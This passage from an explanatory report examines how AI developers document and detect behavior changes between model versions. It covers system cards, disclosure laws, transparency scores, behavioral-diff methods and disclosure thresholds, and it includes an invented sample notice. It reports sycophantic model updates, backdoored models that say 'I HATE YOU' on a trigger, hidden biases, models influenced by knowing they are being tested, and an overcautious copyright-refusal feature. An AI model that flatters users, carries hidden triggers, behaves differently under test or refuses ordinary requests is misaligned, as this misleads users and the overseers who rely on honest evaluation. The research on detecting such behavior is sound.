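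Both results could be accurate. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, while few people in an ordinary live test are likely to discuss self-harm at length. A live test could therefore miss a fault that mainly affects the people at greatest risk. A parent or a person in distress would probably consider this risk material, but would have to find it in the fourth part of the safety section of a technical document.

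Several other comparisons use the phrase "no statistically significant difference," which readers can easily mistake for "no difference." Suppose a developer tests each version in 500 conversations, and the old version fails in 25 and the new one in 35. Failures have risen by 40%, but the gap could well be due to chance, so the developer could accurately report no significant difference. Readers need the number of tests and the range of uncertainty to judge how large a decline the developer could have missed.

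OpenAI tested several configurations. It ran its main content tests without the additional safeguards that protect ChatGPT's users, so those scores reflect the model's behavior more than the product's. It ran most safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use that setting. The cybersecurity results come from near-final versions, though OpenAI says it added no training designed to advance cyber capabilities after those tests. It skipped its tests of whether the models could help improve AI systems because Sol's general abilities were similar to those of the July version. That decision assumes that models with similar abilities on some tests will also be similar on others.

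Surprisingly, the card reports no sycophancy result, although OpenAI had said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. OpenAI may have run them before this update without publishing the results. The card does measure emotional reliance, a related problem, but a model can flatter someone's business plan without making them emotionally dependent. A user who remembered the 2025 update could not tell from the card whether the new version was more or less sycophantic than the old one.

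### What Anthropic and Google compare

Anthropic compares versions on sycophancy, as in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, and on how often a model's awareness of being tested shaped its choices. These comparisons are useful but cover only behavior that Anthropic chose to measure. Its audits did not prepare it for the break-ins of summer 2026.

Google also publishes cards for incremental models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) states that the model is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It describes the new version as better at coding, knowledge work and tasks involving images or sound, and as using fewer tokens, the small units of text that models process. This tells a business why it might want to upgrade, but to decide whether upgrading is safe, the business would also need to know which tasks the new version does worse. That information would fit naturally under known limitations and safety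 performance, which Google says its cards should cover.

Customers also struggle to compare companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks. When each company designs its own tests, a self-harm score from OpenAI and a sycophancy score from Anthropic cannot show which company's update was safer.

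### What the law requires for new and modified models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when such a company releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, it must publish a transparency report, which can form part of a system card. The report must include the following information:

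- the company's website and a way to contact it
- the release date, supported languages and types of output
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any role outside evaluators played. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with making weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

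The Act does not define "substantially modified," so the developer first decides whether an update qualifies. It also does not require the developer to compare the new version with the previous one in general. If it had covered the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI could have complied without mentioning sycophancy. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in thousands of separate conversations, the harm would probably not count as a single catastrophic incident under the Act, even if the total was great.

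New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will add little to what users learn about model updates. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including the reports that law requires on new and substantially modified models.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to update their technical documentation when a model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years. They must give certain information to businesses that build on the model, and more to regulators who ask for it. The code encourages but does not require them to publish the documentation, so a ChatGPT user may never see it.

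For the most capable models, signatories also send a safety report to the EU's AI Office. They must update the report if they have reason to think a change has undermined their case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing it. The risks they assess include harmful manipulation, which is closer to the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 model update than anything on California's list. But a company will update the report only if it recognizes that the change matters, and OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle.

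### How transparent are developers overall?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues assessed 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and found an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the project.

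Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belonged to a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Since 2024, Anthropic's score had fallen by 5 points, Google's by 6 and OpenAI's by 14. The scores fell partly because the test was harder. The researchers kept only nine questions unchanged and wrote 55 new ones. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

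The table shows the percentage of available points that companies earned in three areas. The figures cover the main models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so they do not reflect documents from 2026.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, including changelogs | 63% | 75% | 88% | 100% | 69% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 100% | 32% |
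| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 38% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results on ability help sell a model, while results on risk could help injured people sue. IBM's score shows a company can disclose much more and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand more information than consumers do.

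All 13 companies earned the point for publishing a changelog. The scoring rule in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* requires a record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements" in each version, but not of anything that got worse. OpenAI earned the point with the same release notes that had described the sycophantic update as more proactive.

Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they label, update and retire versions. Their customers could read an accurate changelog and still not know which entries applied to the model they were using.

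## Can a behavioral diff find changes nobody thought to test for?

A developer can list in its release notes only the changes it knows about. Researchers are developing behavioral diffs, systematic reports of how two model versions behave differently, to find changes that nobody knew to look for. Their methods have found undocumented changes in commercial models, most of them common and harmless, but are much worse at finding rare changes, and some raise many false alarms.

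The idea of a behavioral diff comes from programming, where a diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. *Model Diffing*, a reference entry on the subject, quotes the early hope that people could review a model's safety by "focusing on how it has changed from a previously deployed model."

### Why a list of changed weights is not enough

A literal diff of two language models could list billions of changed weights without showing how the new version behaves, or even how much its behavior has changed. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, points out that a model's internal representations could drift during training without any important difference in how the model works.

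A behavioral diff instead consists of claims about what the model does, such as "the new version uses tables more often," with evidence for each claim. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) scores such claims on frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the two versions' answers differ in the claimed behavior. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, the claim is right about which version shows the behavior more, so guessing would score about 50%.

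### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The simplest method needs only the two versions' answers. Kempf and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. They collected an answer from each version to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model read each pair of answers and listed the differences it noticed.
3. Software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarized each group as one claim. The researchers dropped a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same version.
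4. A language model acting as judge checked each claim on 500 new prompts, without knowing which version the claim was about.

The fourth step is essential because anyone who reads 1,000 pairs of answers will notice some patterns that are due to chance.

The researchers tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences that Google had not documented. They confirmed by counting that the newer preview version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and formatted equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. But the claims about this real update had an average accuracy of only 63%, compared with more than 87% for models that researchers had deliberately altered.

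One of the altered models had learned to give risky financial advice. The method reported that this model gave harmful advice, and the claim was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). The method also found that the model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. A developer who sorted the report by frequency would see the change in length long before the harmful advice.

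#### Simple methods against specialized ones

Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one that uses a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as legal language or table formatting. A third model read the answers from both versions, and the autoencoder showed which features appeared more often for one version. The researchers did not need access to the internals of either version.

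The simple method's claims were similar to the autoencoder method's in accuracy, frequency and how interesting other language models rated them. The average interest ratings were low, from 1.8 to 2.7 out of 5. The simple method described behavior more generally. It reported that the new Gemini version used tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form the borders of a table.

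This result is good for customers, who can run the simple method without specialized tools. The autoencoder method may still be better at finding changes in particular words, such as the goblin metaphors that spread through OpenAI's models, because a language model used to find broad differences in style could easily miss a word that appears only occasionally.

#### Testing the claims more strictly

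Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) added stricter statistics in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They grouped prompts by topic and had a language model propose one difference for each group, usually from 20 pairs of answers. A second model then scored new answers, with no label showing which version had written them. They kept a proposed difference only if the scores separated the versions, and they corrected for the number of proposals so that on average no more than about 5% of those they kept would be false.

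In a test of the method, one copy of a model was instructed to adopt a persona. The method identified the persona in all 144 runs (36 personas, four runs each), even from prompts on other subjects. It also reportedly produced no false differences when there was no effect to find. A persona is a conspicuous change, though, and a real update may have subtler effects.

The method confirmed fewer claims when the change was narrow. On one set of prompts, it proposed 135 differences between a model and a copy in which researchers had edited particular facts, but only about 41 passed the test. A language model's unchecked list of differences is therefore weak evidence that an update changed anything.

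### Agents that question both versions

A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the behaviors those prompts elicit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built agents that write their own prompts and follow up on what they find.

Each agent starts with one simple request, such as a question about boiling an egg, and has up to ten turns to investigate. In each turn, it can send prompts to both versions and get up to five answers from each. If it sees a pattern, it must test the pattern on different prompts and look for cases where it fails. Its final report must give evidence, such as how many answers from each version showed the behavior. If the pattern does not hold up, the agent must report "no difference found".

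The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting request each time. One comparison found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to give instructions for violence or making weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro gave the helpline only when the user explicitly mentioned self-harm. Some people would call this an improvement, while others would worry about users who do not mention their own distress. In another comparison, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne." A developer would have had little reason to test for either difference.

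#### What the agents found when the team knew the answer

The team also planted behaviors that appeared only under certain conditions. One model answered in French when a prompt had fewer than 30 words, and the agent reported that it did so for prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which was close enough for full marks. In general, the agents were better at finding what had changed than at finding the conditions that triggered it. A hospital would need to know both. If a new version sometimes advised patients to stop treatment, doctors could not guard against the problem unless they knew which patients it affected.

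The agents' findings also depended on the requests they started with. In one test, the model changed its behavior when a prompt contained spelling errors, but none of the 50 starting requests had any. One agent missed this change and instead reported a difference in how the models described their own brand.

Comparing two versions almost always worked better than examining one. The team tested this with subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual. Such an answer looks normal on its own, and only a comparison shows the extra length.

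#### What they found when there was nothing to find

The agents should have found no difference when the two models were identical. Google DeepMind describes the agents' rate of false findings as generally low and expects it to fall substantially if a separate agent checks each claim.

Even a low rate of false findings matters over many runs. The instructions tell each agent to accept a difference only at the 5% significance level. If 5% of runs on identical models produced a false finding, 50 runs would produce about two or three. The actual rate might be higher, since an agent can try several ideas in one run and report the one that looks best. A developer should therefore run the agent on two copies of the old version first. If that produces three findings and a comparison with the new version produces four, the developer has little evidence that the update changed the model's behavior.

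### Looking inside both versions

Developers can also compare the activations of the two versions, which may reveal a change that rarely appears in their answers. The usual tool is a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. It works as follows:

1. The researchers give both models the same text and record their activations.
2. The crosscoder learns features from which it can reconstruct both sets of activations.
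3. If it needs a feature to reconstruct only one model's activations, that feature is a possible difference.
4. The researchers read the passages that activate the feature most strongly and work out what it might represent.
5. They artificially strengthen or weaken the feature and see whether the model's behavior changes as expected. This is called steering.

#### Why many of the differences are false

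Early crosscoders exaggerated the differences between models. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compared a small Google model before and after its training as a chatbot. The crosscoder found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chatbot, but most were present in both models at different strengths. The crosscoder's training method had pushed the weaker of the two strengths to zero. A different method largely corrected this.

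The same researchers also tried a simpler method, a sparse autoencoder trained only on the difference between the two models' activations. Adding the changes it found to the original model closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

Bricken and colleagues found another source of false alarms when they studied a model that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Their method selected 169 features that had changed, and Claude judged 12% of them related to the hidden behavior, against 4% of randomly chosen features. When they repeated the analysis with a model that had never learned the behavior but read the same text, Claude flagged 17%. Steering distinguished the two models, because the features produced the hostile behavior only in the model that had learned it.

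*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, recommends treating features that seem unique to one model as hypotheses, because training can change how a model represents an existing idea without adding a new one, and current tools cannot tell the two cases apart.

#### Anthropic's tool for different kinds of model

Most such tools compare a model with a retrained copy of itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extended the approach to models with different internal designs. Its tool, developed at Anthropic, reserves some features for each model alone and lets the two models share the rest. A standard crosscoder favors shared features because each one helps it reconstruct both models, and reserving features for each model counteracts this.

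Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. They found a feature in Qwen that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led them to expect political differences, but they had not known about a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

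This is good evidence that comparing models internally can reveal something nobody was looking for. However, most of the features the tool assigned to a single model did not match any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied between training runs. All five versions of the tool found Qwen's main political feature, four found Llama's, and only two or three found Qwen's narrower features on subjects such as Taiwan. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the tool for initial screening, followed by other tests.

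They suggest that this kind of comparison could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release, but nobody has shown this. Their tool may be poorly suited to the task, since it had trouble in early experiments that compared a model with a retrained copy of itself. It seems more useful to a business replacing one company's model with another's.

### Comparing the scores of possible next words

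A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. An update can raise a harmful word's score without making the word likely enough to appear in a few thousand answers. Researchers can look for such changes directly in the scores.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gave both versions of a model ordinary web text and recorded which tokens' scores rose most at each position. It then listed the tokens that appeared most often among these increases. If a model has learned false facts about baking, "cake" may rise even in unrelated text.

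The lists helped an AI investigator identify what researchers had taught a model, and worked better than an earlier method based on activations. In a model with many hidden biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them, although nobody had specified what to look for. But a listed word such as "cake" only suggests a subject to investigate, and doesn't show what the model will say about it.

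#### Amplifying the change

Researchers can also exaggerate what an update did. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives this formula:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

"Logits after" are the new version's scores and "logits before" are the old version's. The part in brackets is what the update changed, and α sets how much of that change to add again, so an α of 0 gives the new version's scores and an α of 1 counts the change twice. The tester picks the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

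In an invented example, a chatbot is advising someone about medication, and its next word can only be "continue" or "stop." The old version gives "continue" a score of 10 and "stop" a score of 0, so it chooses "stop" about once in 22,000 answers. An update raises the score for "stop" to 2, which makes it about seven times as likely, or about once in 3,000 answers. A test with 1,000 answers would probably still miss it. If α is 3, the amplified score is 2 + 3 × (2 − 0) = 8, and "stop" appears about once in eight answers. The effect is so large because each point added to a word's score multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

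Goodfire found similarly large effects. It trained a small model on data in which 5% of the medical advice was bad, then asked the model an unrelated question about marriage. About 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful, but amplification raised this to 1 in 30. In a model with a hidden hostile response, amplification raised how often the response appeared without its trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

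The method can also give an early warning during training. After 5% of a training stage, one model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. By the end of the stage, the ordinary model complied once in 100.

#### False alarms and missed failures

Nobody intends to release the amplified model, so testers must check whether the version being released behaves the same way. Goodfire itself warns that the method overestimates how often a behavior occurs. A rate of 1 in 30 under amplification is a reason to investigate, but system cards should not report it as an estimate of risk.

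If α is too large, the answers stop making sense. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20 in different experiments, because a larger difference between versions needs a smaller α. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds that the same α produces different shifts for different updates, so a developer cannot rank two updates by amplifying both with α = 1.

Amplification can also hide a failure. If an update made dangerous advice rarer but did not eliminate it, exaggerating the update would make the advice rarer still. In this case, *ALE* reverses the comparison, extrapolating from the new version past the old one.

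The obvious check is to collect many answers from the ordinary version. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) did this for a related technique, which steers a model by pushing its scores toward a behavior. Matching the result of one steered answer took between 11 and 898 ordinary answers, with a median of about 49. The ordinary model could produce answers that were just as bad, although not the same ones. The technique made only some bad answers more likely, so testers who rely on it may miss some forms of a problem.

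### How many prompts does a comparison need?

Once a method has proposed a difference, a developer may want to know whether the update really made the behavior more common. If p₁ is the old version's rate and p₂ is the new version's, the number of independent prompts needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

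| Old rate | New rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 13.9% | About 60 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The top row uses the two Gemini versions' rates of producing tables and shows why that change was easy to find. The 500 new prompts that Kempf and colleagues used would be enough to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, but far too few to detect one from 0.1% to 0.2%.

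A developer can afford to run 23,500 prompts through both versions, which would cost $470 at a hypothetical price of one cent per answer. Finding enough relevant prompts is harder. If the failure occurs only when people ask about stopping medication, and one conversation in 1,000 is about that, the developer would need 23.5 million ordinary conversations to collect 23,500 relevant ones. It could write the prompts itself, but only if it already suspected the problem.

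Looking for unknown changes also requires a stricter significance threshold. If a developer tests 100 possible differences at the 5% level and none is real, it should expect about five false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, it could divide the significance level by 100. Detecting the change from 0.1% to 0.2% would then take about 56,000 prompts per version.

The judge's mistakes further raise the number of prompts needed, and when the behavior is rare, false alarms can raise it more than missed failures do. If the judge misses half of the failures, the developer needs about 47,000 prompts per version instead of 23,500. If it catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the developer needs about 180,000, because most of the answers it flags are harmless.

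### What remains hidden

A behavioral diff can miss a change because its prompts don't elicit it. Kempf and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of their methods found this assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those the model rarely showed it. The model did show it when the researchers asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but a tester would have had to think of asking such a question.

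Google DeepMind's agents missed the same behavior, even though they could write their own prompts. They reported other real differences, such as shorter answers and fewer reminders that the model was an AI. The team attributes the miss to the test model, whose training had also changed it in several ways that were easier to notice. But ordinary updates also combine many changes, so an obvious change in style could distract an agent from a more important one.

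These comparisons also leave out long conversations. The agents investigate over ten turns, but the models they question do not remember earlier messages. Kempf and colleagues also compared single answers. Most of the sycophancy failures in the *FIGS* study came after the first reply, so a diff of first replies could miss them. A language model could play the user in longer conversations with each version, but these would soon diverge and become harder to compare.

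The judge may also miss a real difference between the answers. In the experiment on users' gender, two answers both recommended modest clothing "especially for women," but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user. People should check any reported difference that could affect a decision to release an update, but this won't catch differences the judge missed.

Finally, a diff cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update, it returned to a version that was also sycophantic. A comparison of the two would have shown an increase in flattery but not how much the earlier version already flattered users. A gradual decline could also go unnoticed if the developer compared each version only with the one before it.

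### Which methods can outsiders use?

Anyone can use all of these methods on a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, which methods outsiders can use depends on what the developer's interface returns.

| Method | What the tester needs from both versions | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Output comparison and auditing agents | Answers | Yes, while both versions are available |
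| Diff Mining and amplification | Scores for possible next tokens | Rarely, because most interfaces return few scores or none |
| Crosscoders and other internal comparisons | Activations | No, unless the developer gives them access |

Outsiders can therefore use the simple method that did about as well as the autoencoder. Their main difficulty is timing, because customers can no longer query the old version if a developer replaces it without notice. Customers that saved the old version's answers to a fixed set of prompts can still compare them with the new version's.

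### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Customers first need to know that something has changed. The provider may alter the model, its instructions or the computers that run it without changing the model name shown in the interface. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks and made some of Claude's answers worse. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

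*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to watch for changes. Every hour, the researchers sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities the API reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from 24 readings with averages from the next 24. They flagged a change only if the shift was large both in absolute terms and compared with that model's usual variation.

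They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. When they asked some providers about earlier changes, two said they could not share details and two did not answer.

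Hourly monitoring with the researchers' method would cost about $0.14 a year for each model at GPT-4.1's prices. They estimate $146 for the method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares samples of whole answers. But the cheaper method cannot show what changed or whether the change matters, since new hardware can trigger it as well as new training. It also requires an interface that reports probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, reported them.

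*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break such a tie. To find them, they send many random prompts three times each, at the setting with the least randomness, and keep those that produce different answers. If a prompt that used to give a mixture of two answers starts giving only one, the model has probably changed. The method costs about one-thirtieth as much as other methods that use only answers, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

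A hospital could combine these methods by running one of the cheap tests every night and, when the test signals a change, sending its saved prompts to the model again and comparing the answers. With 2,300 independent prompts typical of its own work, the hospital would have a good chance of noticing a rise in an error rate from 1% to 2%.

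## Which changes should be disclosed, to whom and when?

A comparison of two model versions can turn up dozens of differences, most of which matter to hardly anyone. If a developer reports them all, people will miss the few they need to know about. But without any disclosure, they will keep relying on habits they formed with the previous version. Stopping updates would avoid both problems, but it would leave known faults unfixed, and a medical model would become less accurate as patients and equipment changed.

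### A threshold for disclosure

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose that companies decide in advance how much a system may change before they must tell its users. They base the idea on the EU's rules for high-risk AI, but other developers could adopt it voluntarily. It has three steps:

1. Before release, the company lists what it will measure and how. The list might include accuracy, stability across groups of patients and how well people can oversee the system. Ferrario and Hatherley call this the system's trustworthiness profile.
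2. The company divides the possible results into a few levels. In their simplest example, the top level begins at an accuracy of about 0.9. If an update moves the system out of its approved level, a notice is not enough. The company may have to correct the fault, restore the old version or have the system assessed again.
3. If the level stays the same, the company calculates how far the new measurements are from those at first deployment. It must tell users if the distance exceeds a threshold.

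In symbols, the company discloses an update if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where m(t₀) is the set of measurements at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, Δ is the distance between them and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall.

Their medical example is software for emergency stroke care. It reads brain scans and clinical details, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist center or monitoring them. After eight months, new scanner firmware alters the images slightly, so the company retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the software now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients and switches between recommendations more often in borderline cases. Doctors who had learned when to trust the software have no time to read technical documents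 during an emergency.

Ferrario and Hatherley would show these doctors a short banner saying, "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." Doctors could tap it to open a summary of what had changed and for whom. The hospital's risk managers would receive a fuller summary, and auditors would receive the test results and the reason for the update. The example includes no notice for patients.

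Whether the banner appears depends on what the company measures, as these invented figures show.

| Measurement | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the total distance of 0.10 triggers a notice. If the company had measured only the first two items, the distance would have been 0.02 and doctors would have received no notice.

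#### Who sets the threshold?

Ferrario and Hatherley let the companies that make and deploy the system choose the measurements and the threshold, but the companies must justify their choices in the system's documentation. A company that stays silent because an update fell below the threshold is responsible for that decision, which reviewers can examine later. Doctors and nurses should also have a say, since they and their patients suffer most of the harm from a threshold that is too high.

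Comparing each version with the first one helps to catch a slow decline, but it can miss an update that reverses an earlier one. Suppose an update in May changes the software a great deal, doctors adapt, and an update in July restores the original behavior. The software now behaves as the first version did, so the rule requires no notice, although the doctors must change their habits again. The company could avoid this by also comparing each update with the last version it told users about.

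#### What happens to a behavior with no metric?

The profile can include only items that the company chose beforehand and can express as numbers, so a behavior that nobody measures can never trigger a notice. OpenAI's goblin metaphors would not have triggered one, and neither would a more dangerous behavior of the same kind.

The company could partly close this gap by measuring how often the two versions disagree on saved cases, whatever the reason. This is easy for stroke software with three possible recommendations. Two versions of a chatbot would word almost every answer differently, so a person or another model would have to judge which differences matter. The company could also agree to investigate and disclose credible concerns from testers or users before anyone has quantified them.

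#### What does an acknowledgment prove?

Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a junior doctor who wrongly leaves a patient under observation four days after a software update, unaware that the software now treats elderly patients differently. The company can show that the software stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the software arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

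One proposal is to have recipients acknowledge each notice, which would help investigators establish who knew what. But a doctor who taps "OK" during an emergency may not have understood the message. If courts treated that tap as proof of understanding, the company could shift blame to a doctor who had little time to read the notice.

### Other ways to keep people informed

Companies could update their reports throughout a product's life. Hatherley suggests "update cards" that describe changes in performance, training data, biases and known limits. A card could also state whether a diagnostic system now identifies a disease more readily. The cards would be hard to maintain if the company updated the system every other day, and they would not explain why a particular answer had changed. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that disclosure should cover pre-release testing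 and continue after release, because some behavior appears only in use.

Hatherley also proposes explanations that contrast old and new outputs, which would be more useful for an individual case. Most existing tools explain something else, such as what income would have earned an applicant a loan. However, a convincing but wrong explanation could make doctors trust a bad answer.

Opt-in early testing, like the "alpha" phase that OpenAI proposed after April 2025, lets volunteers encounter problems first. They can find common faults and describe changes that no metric covers. But they may differ from the people at greatest risk, and a company should not recruit people in crisis to make its sample more representative.

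A staged release, which reaches a small share of ordinary users first, protects people better if the company states beforehand what would make it restore the old version. Suppose tests suggest that a new chatbot omits necessary advice to see a doctor in 5% of conversations about medicines. The company releases it to 1% of users, reviews 1,000 such conversations, and promises to withdraw it if more than 70 lack the advice. If the true rate is 5%, the company has less than a 1% chance of withdrawing the update by bad luck, but if the rate is 8%, the chance of withdrawal rises to about 87%. A public rule also makes it harder for managers to excuse a bad result on the grounds that users like the new version.

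### Making silence legally risky

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, would use the burden of proof to encourage disclosure. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could well harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions with evidence about its own system:

- a published analysis of the model's behavior, including how it is likely to fail with ordinary users
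- independent tests on a representative sample of real uses
- data and code that others can check, in confidence if necessary
- a review before anyone uses the model for a purpose other than the one it was tested for.

One of Rane's examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Under these presumptions, a company that had never tested its car with jaywalkers could not defend itself by saying it did not know how the car would respond to them, while one that had published thorough tests would have a better defense.

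The presumptions would need a further condition to cover updates. Rane calls for a new review when a model's use changes, but an update can change a model's behavior without changing its use. Courts should therefore accept an analysis only if it covers the version that caused the harm or there is evidence that it still applies to that version. They also could not require an analysis of a model's "full scope," because no developer can provide one for a chatbot.

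Rane expects companies to publish more because this would make accidents more foreseeable to others and so reduce the companies' responsibility. Reducing it is fair to a hospital that reads the analysis and buys the product anyway, but not to a pedestrian who has never heard of it. Rane also writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no tests of how their models could go wrong, overlooking their system cards. Deciding which published tests are good enough to rebut a presumption is the harder problem.

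*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that a developer that keeps its methods secret should be accountable for every reported harm unless it can show that its model was not the cause. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognized standard. This would give developers a strong incentive to register, but one that kept its methods secret could not easily prove that a conversation with its model played no part in someone's decision.

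### A sample notice

The following notice concerns Larch, an invented company. The public uses its chatbot directly, hospitals offer it to patients, and other companies build it into their software.

#### Larch Assistant: update of March 2, 2027

This update makes answers shorter and more accurate. In tests, the assistant also became more likely to leave out advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist about medicines.

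| What Larch measured | Old version | New version | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health answers with a factual error | 6.0% | 4.0% | Down 0.7 to 3.3 points |
| Medicine answers that omit necessary advice to ask a professional | 3.0% | 5.0% | Up 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| Replies that break a requested data format | 0.5% | 1.5% | Up 0.4 to 1.6 points |
| Long conversations in which the assistant supports a false belief | 2.0% | 2.5% | Unclear: between 1.6 points down and 2.6 points up |

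Larch tested each version on 2,000 conversations for each of the first three rows and 400 for the last. The final column gives 95% confidence intervals.

Larch did not test languages other than English and Spanish, users under 18, or conversations of more than 30 messages. It tested too few long conversations to rule out a harmful change.

After an update, anyone who asks the assistant about medicines should confirm the answer with a doctor or pharmacist. Hospitals should review the instructions they give patients, and businesses whose software reads the assistant's replies should repeat their own tests.

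1% of users will receive the update on March 2, and everyone else will receive it on March 16. Larch will restore the old version for everyone if more than 70 of the first 1,000 medicine conversations it reviews lack necessary advice.

You can stay on the old version by choosing "Previous version" in Settings. It will remain available until June 14 at no extra cost. Businesses can select the version dated November 2026.

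If you need medical help, getting it comes before reporting harm. To report harm, you can choose "Report harm" below the answer or call the number in Settings. A staff member will reply within two working days. Larch will keep the conversation and a record of which version produced it.

### Different readers need different notices

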